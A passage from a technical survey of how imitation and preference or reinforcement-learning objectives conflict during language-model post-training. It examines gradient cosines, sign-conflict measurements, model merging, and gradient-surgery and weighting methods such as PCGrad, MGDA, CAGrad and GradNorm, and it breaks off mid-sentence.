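For a joint step to raise the second loss, $g_1$ must be more than twice as long as $g_2$ at a cosine of −0.5, and more than 100 times as long at −0.01. If $g_1$ is shorter than that, the conflict only slows progress on the second loss. With the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) from the first section, a joint step of size 0.01 lowers the second loss by 0.04 instead of 0.05, and $g_1$ would have to be over five times its current length to raise it.

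The ratio on the right is never below 1, so only the loss with the shorter gradient can rise. Changing the mixing weight affects the gradients' lengths but not the sign of their cosine. These results hold for small, plain gradient steps. Common optimizers also rescale each parameter's step and carry over momentum from earlier steps, which can change the direction of the update.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that imitation and reinforcement learning share one objective and so have no intrinsic conflict, but two terms of one objective can still have opposing gradients.

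### A large gap in size and many opposite signs

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrated solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Both started from the same base model and used the same maths problems. Subtracting the base model's parameters from those of each version gives two lists of changes, called task vectors.

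The parameter change from SFT had a norm about 30 times that of the change from reinforcement learning. In most layers, the SFT norm was between 15 and 20, while the reinforcement-learning norm stayed below 1. The two changes had opposite signs on 44.91% of the parameters.

The researchers also measured gradients while training one model on both losses. Their "gradient conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 over the first 100 steps, and its ten-step averages stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. They conclude that the two kinds of training are structurally incompatible at the parameter level and conflict throughout joint training.

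The paper's appendix reports the conflict ratio without defining it. It could be the share of steps on which the cosine between the two gradients was negative, or the share of parameters on which the gradients had opposite signs. An average over parameters or layers seems more likely, because counting steps in a window of ten could only give multiples of 0.1.

### What chance would give

Two unrelated random vectors have opposite signs on about half their entries, and their cosine is negative about half the time. Chance would therefore produce a conflict ratio of about 0.5 under either definition. Strong opposition would push it towards 1.

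If the entries of two vectors follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, a share $d$ of opposite signs corresponds to a cosine of $\cos(\pi d)$. The 44.91% then gives a cosine of about +0.16, which is weak agreement. If the ratio of 0.505 is also a share of opposite signs, it gives −0.016, and one gradient would have to be over 60 times as long as the other before a joint step raised either loss. These conversions are rough because real weight changes aren't normally distributed. Some of the gap between 44.91% and 50% may also come from parameters that reinforcement learning left unchanged.

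Counting signs also ignores the size of the entries. The vectors (10, −1, −1) and (10, 1, 1) differ in sign on two of their three entries, yet their cosine similarity is 0.96.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found that, among the largest 10% of the reinforcement-learning changes, 48.33% had the opposite sign to the SFT change. When they kept only the largest 10% of the SFT changes and set the rest to zero, the figure fell to 7.1%. They infer that many conflicts come from small, unimportant entries. But a zero can't have the opposite sign to anything, so zeroing 90% of the SFT entries at random would have reduced the figure even further, to about 4.8%.

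Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured cosines between the weight changes from SFT and reinforcement learning, using random matrices of the same shapes as a baseline. They used only the part of each change that recombines directions the pretrained weight matrix already uses. When the two methods started separately from the same base model, the cosines ranged from 0.009 to 0.146, apart from one much higher value. All were above the range expected by chance, so the changes agreed weakly.

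The results were more mixed when reinforcement learning or DPO followed SFT. The cosine between the changes made by the two stages differed from chance in 9 of 12 cases, six negative and three positive, but all nine values were tiny. The second stage may therefore undo a little of the first, but does not strongly reverse it.

Yu and colleagues compared the gradients of two losses while training Qwen3-1.7B to shop in a simulated online store. One loss rewarded successful purchases. The other was a form of imitation in which a copy of the model, given written advice about the task, scored the words the model had sampled. The cosine between the gradients was negative on 48.2% of 2,741 small batches. Conflict was therefore no more common than the 50% expected by chance, and if the batches were independent, the rate was just within two standard errors of that figure.

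The true gradients can conflict even when the measured cosine is near chance, because small-batch gradients are noisy. Suppose the true gradients have a cosine of −0.5 but account for only 2% of each measured gradient's squared length. If the noise in the two gradients is unrelated, the measured cosine will be about −0.01. Over many steps, the noise partly averages out while the conflict accumulates, so weight changes over a whole training run are less affected by noise. The weight changes from separate runs agreed slightly.

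### Where the difference in size comes from

The 30-to-1 gap is far from what chance would produce, but it depends on the training settings as well as the losses. With Adam-family optimizers, which are standard for language models, the distance a model moves depends heavily on the learning rate, the number of steps, and how consistently the steps point the same way. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues took their 7B models from an earlier project. For the models they trained themselves, they used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. If the earlier project used similar settings, this 50-fold difference alone could explain the gap.

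The exception in Qi and colleagues' comparison was a pair of Qwen3-14B models, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, using matched data and computation. The changes from training were almost equal in length and had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Qi and colleagues infer that data and training budget matter more than the choice of algorithm.

However, a cosine this high is surprising for two separate runs. It could also arise if both models had inherited an earlier round of training that the comparison counted as part of each change. That would also explain why the reinforcement-learning change in this pair was at least 16 times as large, relative to the original weights, as the changes in four other runs that started from a base model.

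Imitation gradients may still be larger in some settings. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the imitation gradient as a reinforcement-learning gradient divided by the model's probability of producing the demonstration. The reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 1%, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward would have an expected gradient 100 times smaller, because the model would rarely sample the demonstration.

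In Yu and colleagues' runs on household tasks in a text-based simulator, the weighted imitation gradient was typically only 0.9 to 1.3% as long as the reward gradient. The mixing weight was 0.01, so the two gradients were about equally long before weighting. At the weighted sizes, the reward gradient can raise the imitation loss once the cosine between the two gradients falls below about −0.01, but the imitation gradient can't raise the reward loss at any cosine. The difference in size therefore determines which loss can rise, and most of that difference came from the developer's choice of weight.

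### Merging separately trained models

If the two kinds of training were truly incompatible, adding their weight changes together should produce a poor model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tested this with a merged model of the form

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+a\,\tau_{\text{SFT}}+b\,\tau_{\text{RL}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\tau_{\text{RL}}$ are the two changes and $a$ and $b$ are single numbers. Their method, Decoupled Test-time Synthesis (DoTS), keeps the largest 30% of the entries in each change and rescales them to restore the original norm. It then tries 100 settings of $a$ and $b$ on 64 questions without answer keys. It favours settings whose sampled answers agree with one another, and it also checks that the model doesn't find the text improbable. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

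| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 |
| SFT | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 |
| Joint training on both losses | 40.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Plain sum of the two changes ($a=b=1$, no pruning) | 47.8 |
| DoTS without pruning | 49.1 |
| DoTS | 49.3 |

The plain sum scored higher than either source model despite the 30-fold gap in size and the opposite signs on 45% of the parameters, so neither figure is evidence that the changes are incompatible. Pruning to remove sign conflicts added only 0.2 points to DoTS and 0.9 points to the plain sum.

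The search selected $a=0.79$ and $b=1.82$. With these values, the SFT change is still about 13 times as long as the reinforcement-learning change, but the shorter change evidently contributes a good deal, so the length of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

Two standard merging methods did badly on the same models. TIES, which resolves sign disagreements before combining the changes, scored 37.8, and DARE, which deletes entries at random and rescales the rest, scored 14.5. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues attribute much of this to the difference in size, but the plain sum did well despite the same difference.

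Joint training did worse than either method alone, which is better evidence of interference than the sign counts are. But the result comes from one recipe, and a badly chosen mixing weight could also explain it. LUFFY, a stronger joint-training method, reached 49.2. DoTS used about 20 GPU-hours, roughly 3% of what LUFFY needed to reach that score. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the two source models, and the SFT model alone took 192 GPU-hours.

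The researchers expected merging to work partly because the largest SFT and reinforcement-learning changes fell in somewhat different parts of the network. The evidence for this is mixed. SFT changed the normalisation layers more in both architectures they examined, but the main text and appendix contradict each other about which method accounts for the larger share of changes in the 7B model's output layer.

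DoTS also improved on both source models in its other tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that is much weaker at maths, SFT scored 7.9, reinforcement learning 8.6 and the merged model 9.9. A better SFT model, trained on harder problems, scored 17.3 and raised the merged score to 22.6. The only test involving DPO used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math. SFT scored 23.5, DPO 28.1 and the merged model 30.3.

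### Conflict between tasks

Two other studies compare SFT and reinforcement learning by how much conflict each causes between tasks. This comparison shows which kind of training is more likely to damage existing abilities, but it doesn't measure whether the two losses oppose each other.

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, logic and code. When they trained on one task after another, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered accuracy by an average of 23.1% relative to the starting model, while reinforcement learning raised it by 24.9%. Logic accounted for about three quarters of the SFT decline, with accuracy falling from 31% to 9%. When they mixed all the tasks, SFT raised accuracy by 7.4% and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.6%, so the SFT decline was largely due to training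 on the tasks in sequence.

The SFT weight changes had an average norm of 7.4, compared with 0.03 for reinforcement learning. The cosine between changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 for reinforcement learning, but between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value for SFT. Zhu and colleagues treat the larger cosines as a sign of conflict. By the first-order argument, however, only negative cosines imply conflict, and positive ones mean the tasks help each other. Some SFT changes pointed in opposite directions, including those for mathematics and code.

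Zhu and colleagues' explanation concerns GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. These scores add up to zero, so any gradient component that all the answers share cancels out. If two answers have log-probability gradients of (5, 1) and (5, −1) and relative scores of +1 and −1, their average contribution is (0, 1). Imitating the first answer would instead give (5, 1). They prove that the inner product between two tasks' gradients is bounded by the gradients' overall size under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but by their variation within each group under GRPO. The theorem limits how strongly the tasks can help or harm each other.

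Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged them in pairs. Merging with TIES reduced accuracy by an average of 19% for models trained with SFT and 7.1% for those trained with GRPO. Simply averaging the parameters reduced it by 22% and 17%, so much of GRPO's advantage depends on the merging method. Zhu and colleagues combined four tasks at once and found a larger difference. Adding together the parameter changes from SFT kept about 66% of the separate models' performance, compared with about 95% for reinforcement learning.

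Ren and colleagues included rejection fine-tuning as a control, in which the model imitates those of its own answers that passed a check. On mathematics, the norm of the weight change was 6.50 for SFT, 2.36 for rejection fine-tuning and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore comes from training on answers the model did not write, rather than from imitation itself.

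Their main measure of conflict depends heavily on the size of the weight changes. They multiply two tasks' weight changes entry by entry, keep the negative products and take the norm. For mathematics and code, the SFT changes were 8.3 and 10.9 times as long as the reinforcement-learning ones, so this measure would be about 91 times larger for SFT even if each task's changes pointed in the same direction under both methods.

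Another of their tests separates the effects of direction and distance. They moved each model's parameters towards the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. Random movement barely affected either kind of model. Moving towards the merged model clearly hurt the SFT model but not the reinforcement-learning one. The damage to the SFT model therefore depended on which direction its parameters moved, not just how far.

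### Human preferences and DPO

Almost all these measurements use rewards that a program can verify. A correct demonstration and a correctness check generally favour the same final answer, so there is less scope for conflict than when people judge style or length. In the wine example, where raters preferred a short answer to the demonstrated essay, the cosine was −0.97. The near-chance figures from mathematics and shopping tasks may be a poor guide to conflicts over style or length.

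None of these studies reports a cosine between the SFT and DPO gradients of one model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) compares the gradients of two successive DPO objectives, so it measures conflict between two sets of preferences. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues measured the cosine between the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected answers, $g_w$ and $g_l$.

These two gradients are enough to calculate the missing cosine when the chosen answer is also the demonstration. The imitation gradient is then $-g_w$, and the DPO gradient is a positive multiple of $-(g_w-g_l)$, so

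$$\cos(g_{\text{SFT}},g_{\text{DPO}})=\frac{\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|\,\|g_w-g_l\|}$$

For the earlier example with $g_w=(2,1)$ and $g_l=(4,-1)$, the cosine between the imitation and DPO gradients is −0.32. The cosine is negative exactly when a small DPO step would make the chosen answer less probable. Such a drop in probability, called likelihood displacement, is therefore evidence that imitation and DPO conflict, even when both favour the same answer. Studies have repeatedly found that plain DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers, which suggests that this conflict is common but doesn't show how strongly the gradients oppose each other.

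## Gradient surgery and adaptive weights compared with a tuned weighted sum

When a joint step on imitation and preference raises one of the two losses, a developer can change the mixing weight. Gradient surgery instead changes the conflicting gradients before each update, and adaptive weighting recomputes the weights during training. Most of these methods come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. These methods rarely beat a fixed weighted sum with tuned weights. Two recent versions for language models change only the imitation gradient, so they favour the reward by design.

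### Pareto optimality

One model dominates another if none of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it. The losses of all Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. Suppose model A has an imitation loss of 1.0 and a preference loss of 0.6, model B has 1.4 and 0.4, and model C has 1.5 and 0.5. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other.

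Pareto optimality therefore rules out solutions where one loss could be lowered without raising the other, but it doesn't determine which signal wins. In the wine example where the two signals fully oppose each other, raising the short answer's probability always lowers the preference loss and raises the imitation loss, so every probability between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal in the two-answer model.

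Any model that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a lower sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also show that if the losses are convex, every Pareto optimal model minimises some weighted sum. In that case, no algorithm can beat training to convergence on a weighted sum with the right weights.

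Gradients show only how the losses change near the current model, so most methods aim for a weaker property called Pareto stationarity, which means that no direction lowers both losses to first order. This happens when either gradient is zero or when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

### Four ways to combine two gradients

Let the imitation gradient be $g_1=(3,0)$ and the preference gradient be $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their cosine similarity is −0.71, and the imitation gradient is about twice as long. With equal weights, the sum is (2, 1), and a small gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the imitation loss by $6\eta$ but raises the preference loss by $\eta$.

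PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, leave the gradients alone if their cosine similarity is zero or positive. If it is negative, they project each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other one:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

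The update uses the sum of the projected gradients, $g_1'+g_2'$. In the example, $g_1\cdot g_2=-3$, so the projected gradients are (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1.5, 2.5), and the update now reduces both losses.

For very small steps, the plain sum lowers the total loss faster than any other direction of the same length. But Yu, Kumar and colleagues proved that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than a plain step when the gradients conflict strongly enough, their lengths differ enough, the total loss curves sharply along its gradient, and the step is large. Under these conditions, a plain step lowers the dominant loss less, and raises the other loss more, than the gradient predicts.

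The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. For two conflicting gradients, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give the solution in closed form:

$$d=c_1g_1+(1-c_1)g_2,\qquad c_1=\frac{\|g_2\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}$$

Here $c_1$ is 5/17, so $d$ is about (0.18, 0.71), and both losses fall by $0.53\eta$. The decreases are equal because, for a step of fixed length, MGDA's direction makes the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible.

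MGDA gives more weight to the shorter gradient. The DPO gradient shrinks as the model improves, so in preference training MGDA would put most of the weight on the loss that needs the least improvement. If $g_2$ shrinks to a tenth of its length, its weight rises from 71% to 97%, and the length of the combined gradient falls from 0.73 to 0.10.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays near the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for a direction that helps the worse-off loss:

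$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the direction may depart from the average. In the example, where the average is $g_0=(1,0.5)$, setting $c=0.5$ gives a direction of about (0.60, 0.90), which lowers both losses. If $c$ were below about 0.32, the preference loss would still rise.

*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) describes GradNorm, which adjusts the weights so that the weighted gradients have comparable lengths. GradNorm measures the length of each weighted gradient and divides each loss by its starting value to see how fast the model is learning that task. It then sets a longer target length for the slower tasks, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the gradient lengths closer to their targets, and rescales the weights to keep their sum fixed. An exponent controls how much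 learning speed affects the targets. When the exponent is zero, all the targets are equal, and the weights in the example settle at 0.64 for imitation and 1.36 for preference.

The imitation loss usually can't fall to zero, even when the model has learned all it can from the demonstrations. With a larger exponent, GradNorm may then treat imitation as a slowly learned task and raise its weight.

The table compares the update directions. Multiplying the imitation gradient by $\alpha$ while keeping the preference weight at 1 would give the direction in each row.

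| Method | Direction | Change in imitation loss per unit of step size | Change in preference loss per unit of step size | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | −6 | +1 | 1 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.60, 0.90) | −1.8 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | −4.5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| GradNorm, equal lengths | (0.56, 1.36) | −1.7 | −0.80 | 0.47 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.42 |
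| Preference gradient only | (−1, 1) | +3 | −2 | 0 |

Any $\alpha$ between one third and two thirds lowers both losses here, so for a single step, a well-chosen weight can do anything these methods do. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) proved that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses at each step. Any advantage these methods have must therefore come from changing the weights during training.

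### Disputes with no shared improvement

In the wine dispute, no step can lower both losses. Training can change only one number in the two-answer model, the log-odds, so the two gradients are exactly opposed everywhere. PCGrad projects both gradients to zero, and MGDA finds weights at which they cancel. Neither method moves the model, so the starting model determines which answer wins.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They proved that with convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the noise in small batches to prevent exact opposition in practice. A language model has billions of parameters and is trained on many prompts, so its two gradients will almost never be exact opposites. Still, a method that accepts only updates that improve both objectives will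 make little progress on the part of the data where the signals disagree.

In the two-answer model, CAGrad ends with the same winner as a weighted sum with the same weights, but takes smaller steps. Its direction must stay within $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$. Because $c$ is below 1, the direction can be zero only where $g_0$ is zero, which is also where the weighted sum stops.

### Weighted sums in multi-task learning

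Xin and colleagues tested whether special optimizers reach better trade-offs than a weighted sum can. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, which they expected to interfere with each other because the languages are so different. The models trained on 41 million French examples and 26 million Chinese ones. To vary the weights, they varied the share of French examples in each batch between 10% and 90%. They compared the resulting trade-off curve with the results of MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods, one of which draws its weights at random. They used the same batch size and number of steps for all models and tuned the learning rate for each method.

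Every special optimizer produced results on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. The weights that PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm assigned barely changed in most training runs, which explains why these methods behaved like fixed weights. The result was the same for French and German.

For French and Romanian, the weighted sum did significantly better on the test data than the special optimizers. Romanian had only 610,000 examples, and a split of about 30 to 70 between the languages gave the best test results on both, but the special optimizers settled near equal weights. On the training data they again fell on the weighted-sum curve, so the models differed in how well they generalised.

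Special optimizers also need more computation because most of them calculate a separate gradient for each task. In the French and Chinese experiment, this cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that a deeper network was a better use of the extra computation. A network four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at about 5.5 steps a second and improved the results for both languages.

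They also suggest why earlier papers reported gains. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. When Xin and colleagues simulated such searches with different starting values, the best result varied six to seven times as much as it did across random seeds. A new method can therefore appear to win because its grid happened to include a better learning rate, and repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't reveal this.

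Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They gave every task a weight of 1 and applied standard ways to prevent overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, switching off random parts of the network during training, and stopping early. They tested this on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks. No special optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the face data. With 50 robot tasks, PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week, compared with 15 hours for the plain sum.

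Their explanation is that the special optimizers themselves reduce overfitting. MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, including many where the total loss could still fall, so it often fits the training data less closely. On the face dataset, the plain sum with no other protection against overfitting reached similar accuracy if training stopped earlier. Reducing overfitting would also matter for imitation and preference data, but it is unrelated to resolving conflicts between them.

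The studies disagree about equal weights. Xin and colleagues argue that each special optimizer reaches a different point on the same curve, usually not the one equal weights give. Yang and colleagues found a large gap between equal and tuned weights on a street-scene benchmark with three tasks. Equal weights made performance 10.6% worse on average than separate networks for each task, while the best weights from 20 trials made it 1.4% better. GradNorm did slightly worse than equal weights, at 12.1% below the separate networks. A new method that beats only equal weights may therefore be no better than a short search over weights.

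### Trade-offs that no weighted sum can reach

Without convexity, tuning the weights may not reach every Pareto-optimal model. Suppose only three models are possible, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, while the third always has 0.6, so minimizing a weighted sum never selects the third.

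Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions even in a simple network, where tasks share one linear hidden layer and each has its own linear output trained with squared error. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one model is best at every task, and any positive weights find it. With fewer units, improving one task can make another worse. The achievable results then lie on several curved surfaces, and balanced models can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet, which no choice of weights can reach. The paper also reports that, on a real dataset, specialized optimizers found balanced solutions that the weighted sums had missed.

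The valley depends on how the tasks relate. With a single hidden unit, the whole Pareto front lies on one surface only if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no pair has a negative inner product. This is impossible for three tasks if every pair starts with a negative inner product, but always possible for two, because one flip is enough. The possible results for two tasks lie on an ellipse, and a weighted sum can reach every point on its Pareto optimal side.

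This failure doesn't carry over directly to imitation and preference, since they are only two losses. It also doesn't arise in the theoretical model of Fernando and colleagues, where both losses are convex, so a weighted sum can reach any Pareto optimal compromise with the right weights. Whether it arises in real language models, which are neither linear nor convex, remains an open question.

Hu and colleagues' wide network can do all its tasks perfectly only because the tasks are compatible, unlike the two sides of the wine dispute.

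### Finding weights in a single run

Tuning a weighted sum takes a lot of compute if every candidate weight needs its own training run. Yang and colleagues looked for training measurements that would predict which weights work well. Across 19 settings on the street-scene data, the better weights gave the tasks weighted gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. They also gave the matrix of gradients a low condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A value near 1 means the gradients have similar lengths and point in nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity between gradients couldn't predict which weights work well, because the weights don't affect it.

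Their method, AutoScale, uses these measurements in two phases. In the first, it divides training into short windows and records the gradients and losses in each. At the end of each window, it computes the weights that would have given the best value of a chosen measurement and applies them in the next window. In the second phase, it averages the weights from the last few windows and uses that average for the rest of training. Yang and colleagues report that AutoScale consistently outperformed existing optimizers on several datasets, without a search over many runs.

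Scaling the two gradients to equal length would also keep a small joint step from raising either loss. But this treats imitation and preference as equally important, and developers can't tell from the gradients which source deserves more trust. A developer who trusts the demonstrations more than the raters would want different weights.

### Conflicting preferences in language models

Several groups have applied these methods to language models with two or more sets of preferences. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted CAGrad as RACO in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. RACO sums several DPO gradients, using weights the user chooses, and adds a CAGrad correction. The correction is also a mixture of these gradients, and RACO limits each gradient's share to the weight the user gave it. Without this limit, the correction for a neglected objective can override the user's choice.

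One test compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses for training models to write summaries that are both good and short. Human raters judged quality, and the shorter summary in each pair was automatically preferred for brevity. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was the longer one. Both methods used the same five quality weights, from 0.2 to 0.8. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and brevity at both ends of the curve and in the middle.

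RACO's higher combined score must come from the 40% of pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one. The researchers scored each objective by a function of the log-probability gap between its winner and its loser. In the other pairs, the objectives pick opposite winners, so the two scores always add up to 1 and one can rise only as much as the other falls.

A second test used questions with safety risks, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers with an emphasis on harmlessness. RACO beat the weighted sum in 10 of 12 combinations of model and weight, with win rates from 48% to 70%. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 83 questions, which would make the standard error about 5.5 percentage points. Only three of the 12 win rates are more than two standard errors above 50%.

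The researchers swept the baseline weights in this study, so those weights were not a weak point. But they also tuned RACO's constant $c$ for each kind of model, with values from 0.4 to 0.8, and a weighted sum has no equivalent setting. Their convergence theorem shows that RACO can stop only where the gradient of the user's weighted sum is zero. If both methods had trained to convergence on convex losses, they would have reached the same minimum. RACO's advantage must therefore come from the path that training takes or from real losses not being convex.

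Vári-Kakas and colleagues tried to correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its current loss before computing the MGDA weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. They reason that an objective with a high loss and a small gradient is still far from its optimum. They trained small Gemma and Qwen models on UltraFeedback with four separate DPO losses, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following.

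For Gemma, the new method beat equal weights on every objective by 0.3 to 0.7 points, measured as wins minus losses against the best dataset answers. On overall quality, it was the only method to improve significantly on the starting model, by 2.3 points. The researchers fixed the baseline weights at one quarter each and did not search for better ones. They also note that the four objectives overlap, and that their large $\beta$ of 0.5 pulls all the gradients towards the same reference model, which leaves less conflict to resolve.

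The MGDA-Decoupled paper credits part of the method's success to all four losses having the same form. Adding an imitation loss would bring back the problem of scale. Summing that loss over a 200-token answer instead of averaging it multiplies both the loss and its gradient by 200. The ratio of loss to gradient stays the same, so MGDA-Decoupled would compute the same weight but apply it to a gradient 200 times as large.

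In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) account for differences in how far each loss can fall. They first train a specialist model on each preference dataset. Then they train a general model, giving more weight to the dataset where it trails the specialist most and ignoring examples where it has caught up. Subtracting the specialist's loss resembles the optimality gap, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss.

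In a test combining chat and coding preferences, reweighting the datasets in this way gave an average benchmark score of 41.8, compared with 35.5 for equal sampling and 39.4 for averaging the specialists' parameters. When the researchers combined helpfulness with harmlessness, their best version led equal sampling by only 0.6 points. They compared their method with two standard mixtures but did not search over fixed weights, so a better fixed mixture might have produced part of the larger gain.

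### Rules that favour the reward

PCGrad projects both gradients, so neither loss has priority. Two methods that combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning do give one loss priority. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both losses when the inner product of the gradients is positive and discards the imitation loss otherwise. Discarding it corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the imitation loss rises by $3\eta$.

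*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule. When the gradients conflict, it projects the imitation gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the reward gradient and leaves the reward gradient unchanged. If the reward gradient in the example is (−1, 1), the projected imitation gradient is (1.5, 1.5) and the total is (1.5, 1.5) + (−1, 1) = (0.5, 2.5). The reward loss falls by $2\eta$, the same as without the imitation loss.

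The imitation loss has no such guarantee. It falls by $1.5\eta$ here because the imitation gradient is long. If that gradient were (1, 0) instead of (3, 0), the projected total would be (−0.5, 1.5), and the imitation loss would rise by $0.5\eta$. Under either rule, a small step can raise the imitation loss but never the reward loss, so the choice of which gradient to protect decides the conflict before anyone measures the data.

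Zeng, Sun and colleagues made this choice because they wanted demonstrations to speed up reinforcement learning on text classification. Their model writes a guess, then reasoning, then an answer. The imitation loss applies only to the guess, and reinforcement learning trains everything else. Yao, Huang and colleagues trained agents to operate seven categories of phone apps, one category at a time. They had found that supervised fine-tuning erased earlier skills more than reinforcement learning did, so they used the reward gradient to protect those skills.

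The GTA results show that combining the two signals helped, but they don't show whether the conflict rule contributed. On movie reviews with five levels of sentiment, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.7% with supervised fine-tuning, 58.6% with reinforcement learning and 61.6% with GTA. When the researchers trained the guess with reinforcement learning too, the score fell to 57.4%, so the demonstrations mattered. But they set both loss weights to 1 without tuning them, and they report no run that added the two losses without the conflict rule. The guess and the final answer also share the same correct label, which limits how much the two signals can conflict.

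Yao and colleagues tested their rule separately. The table shows the share of individual actions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B got right after training on all seven categories.

| Training | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.53% |
| Both, with imitation only where the model's own attempts fail | 81.90% |
| The same, with projection | 82.10% |
| The same, with a changing imitation weight | 82.23% |
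| The same, with projection and a changing weight | 82.33% |

Projection added 0.2 points with a fixed imitation weight and 0.1 points with a changing one. The changing weight starts low, rises as each new category begins, and later falls as the model becomes more certain of its actions. The researchers tried three fixed weights, 0.01, 0.2 and 1, which scored 81.90%, 81.58% and 81.62%. The smallest did best, and a finer search might close some of the remaining 0.43-point gap to the full method.

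Noise may be one reason projection has little effect. In *Careful with that Scalpel*, Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024) studied the same one-sided projection for a main loss and a less important one. They showed that if the noise in a batch's main gradient is much larger than the gradient itself, projection removes on average only $1/p$ of the other gradient, where $p$ is the number of parameters. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is almost nothing, so the method is practically an ordinary weighted sum. They instead project against a running average of the main gradient over many batches, which cancels much of the noise.

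Noise would affect GTA's rule differently. If the two gradients appear to conflict on about half of all batches, as unrelated gradients do, the rule discards the imitation gradient about half the time. On average, this is roughly equivalent to cutting the imitation weight from 1 to 0.5, which a developer could do without computing separate gradients.

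## Training in sequence, jointly or in alternation

Weighted sums and gradient surgery use both losses throughout training. Most developers instead train on the demonstrations first, then on the preference pairs. This procedure has no explicit mixing weight, but the order, lengths and learning rates of the stages have a similar effect.

### Stage length and learning rate as weights

In the second stage of sequential training, only the second loss determines the updates. If an update raises the first loss, no gradient from that loss corrects it, so a long enough second stage tends to override the first where the two disagree.

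During short stages the gradients barely change. If the two stages have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ steps, plain gradient descent changes the parameters by about

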